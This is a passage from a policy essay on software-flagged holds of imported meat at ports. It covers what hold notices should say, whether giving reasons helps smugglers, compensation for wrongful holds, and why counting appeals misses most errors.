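| Who can release the goods | Name and direct number of the official veterinarian on duty, and of a deputy |
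| Decision due | 20:20 today, six hours after this notice |
| If we refuse the goods | Which decisions you can appeal, where, and by what date |

The agent needs to know that software made the finding, because a misreading is then one of the first things to check. If an officer had already compared the date with the page, the agent would have more reason to contact the exporter. The image also helps the agent check for a misreading, because it shows the long upstroke.

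The named person must have the power to release the load. For meat, this is the official veterinarian, not a helpdesk or a port health officer. If the veterinarian's shift ends before the deadline, the case passes to the deputy with the evidence attached, so the agent doesn't have to start again.

Most of these entries already exist in the decision record, and a simple program can copy them into the notice. An LLM shouldn't write the reasons freely, because it could invent a rule or describe a fault that the system didn't find. The applicant in the Canadian immigration case could see that the job duties in her refusal letter were false, but an importer who receives a plausible but invented rule may spend two days trying to comply with it.

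Participants in the certification group at the FSA Science Council's workshop also suggested visual maps of the evidence and a structured account of the AI's reasoning. These would help the officer reviewing the hold, but an agent with a lorry waiting first needs the date, the page and a phone number.

### Whether reasons teach evasion

Authorities may worry that detailed notices help smugglers. If a notice explained that a forged stamp was two millimetres too wide, the forger could correct it on the next certificate. Repeated notices could also reveal which patterns across loads the system flags.

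The risk of helping dishonest traders evade the checks justifies withholding some details, but not the reason for an ordinary hold. The rule that a veterinarian must sign before the goods leave is already public, so telling an importer which date broke the rule reveals little. A dishonest trader can also learn what the system catches without being given reasons, by sending ten loads with a different altered field on each certificate and seeing which are held.

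An authority can tell every importer which field, page and rule caused the hold without revealing its thresholds, confidence scores or methods for spotting forgeries. If it suspects a forged stamp on a Polish certificate, it can say that it is confirming the certificate with the Polish authorities and when it expects an answer. A senior officer who had no part in the hold should see the full evidence, and so should a court if the importer appeals.

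When a notice doesn't explain an objection because officers suspect fraud, an honest importer will find it hard to answer. The senior officer should therefore review these holds without waiting for the importer to ask. The authority should also count them, since officers under pressure may start to describe ordinary discrepancies as suspected fraud to avoid giving reasons.

### Claiming for the loss

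An importer who loses shelf life to a wrongful hold may want the authority to pay for it, but none of Article 7, Article 65 or the Welsh appeal rule provides for compensation. English courts don't award damages merely because a public body acted unlawfully, so the importer would need another ground, such as negligence or deliberate abuse of power. Insurance may not cover the loss either, because standard cargo policies usually exclude losses from delay.

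British law is more generous to owners of food that officers detain under the Food Safety Act 1990. The officer must decide within 21 days whether the food is safe, and if they withdraw the detention notice, the authority must compensate the owner for any fall in the food's value. Twenty-one days is too long for chilled chicken, but compensation could also work at a port, where the authority could pay the importer a fixed amount for each day of a hold whenever its records show that the software misread a legible page.

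If a port wrongfully held 50 loads like this one in a month, full compensation would cost £70,000 for six-hour holds and £1.12 million for four-day holds (both figures are illustrative). Paying compensation would give the authority a financial reason to review holds quickly and to include importers' losses when it sets its thresholds. But it would also give the authority a reason to release doubtful loads, so the payments should come from a budget that the officers and their managers don't control.

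### Errors that appeals don't reveal

Most importers with a good case will still not appeal. If p is the chance of winning, R the amount the importer would recover and C the cost of the appeal, appealing makes financial sense only when

p × R > C

If an appeal costs £5,000 and has an 80% chance of success (illustrative figures), it makes financial sense only if winning would recover more than £6,250. An importer of a single pallet worth £2,000 would lose money even by winning. If the goods have spoiled and the law provides no compensation, large importers would also recover almost nothing. They may still appeal to keep a refusal off their record, because authorities consider past compliance when deciding how to respond to a later breach.

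Successful challenges are therefore a poor measure of wrongful holds. In the running example, the system makes 495 wrongful holds. Suppose importers contest 60 of these, win 48 and take one to court. An authority that counted successful challenges would find about a tenth of the wrongful holds. If it counted only court appeals, it would find at most one.

Large importers have customs staff who can answer a notice within an hour, while a small importer may pay for a replacement certificate because it seems easier than arguing. If developers correct the system using only contested holds, it will improve most on the documents that large importers send. At the workshop, participants in the session on manufactured foods said that very small businesses need tailored support because they lack money and technical expertise. A port can help them by staffing a phone line and by reopening similar holds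 itself when one importer proves that the software misread a certificate.

Nobody appeals the clearance of an unlawful load, because the importer has no reason to complain and the people who eat the meat don't know that a document check took place. Michigan's review similarly could not count the fraud that MiDAS had missed, because it re-examined only people whom the agency had accused of fraud.
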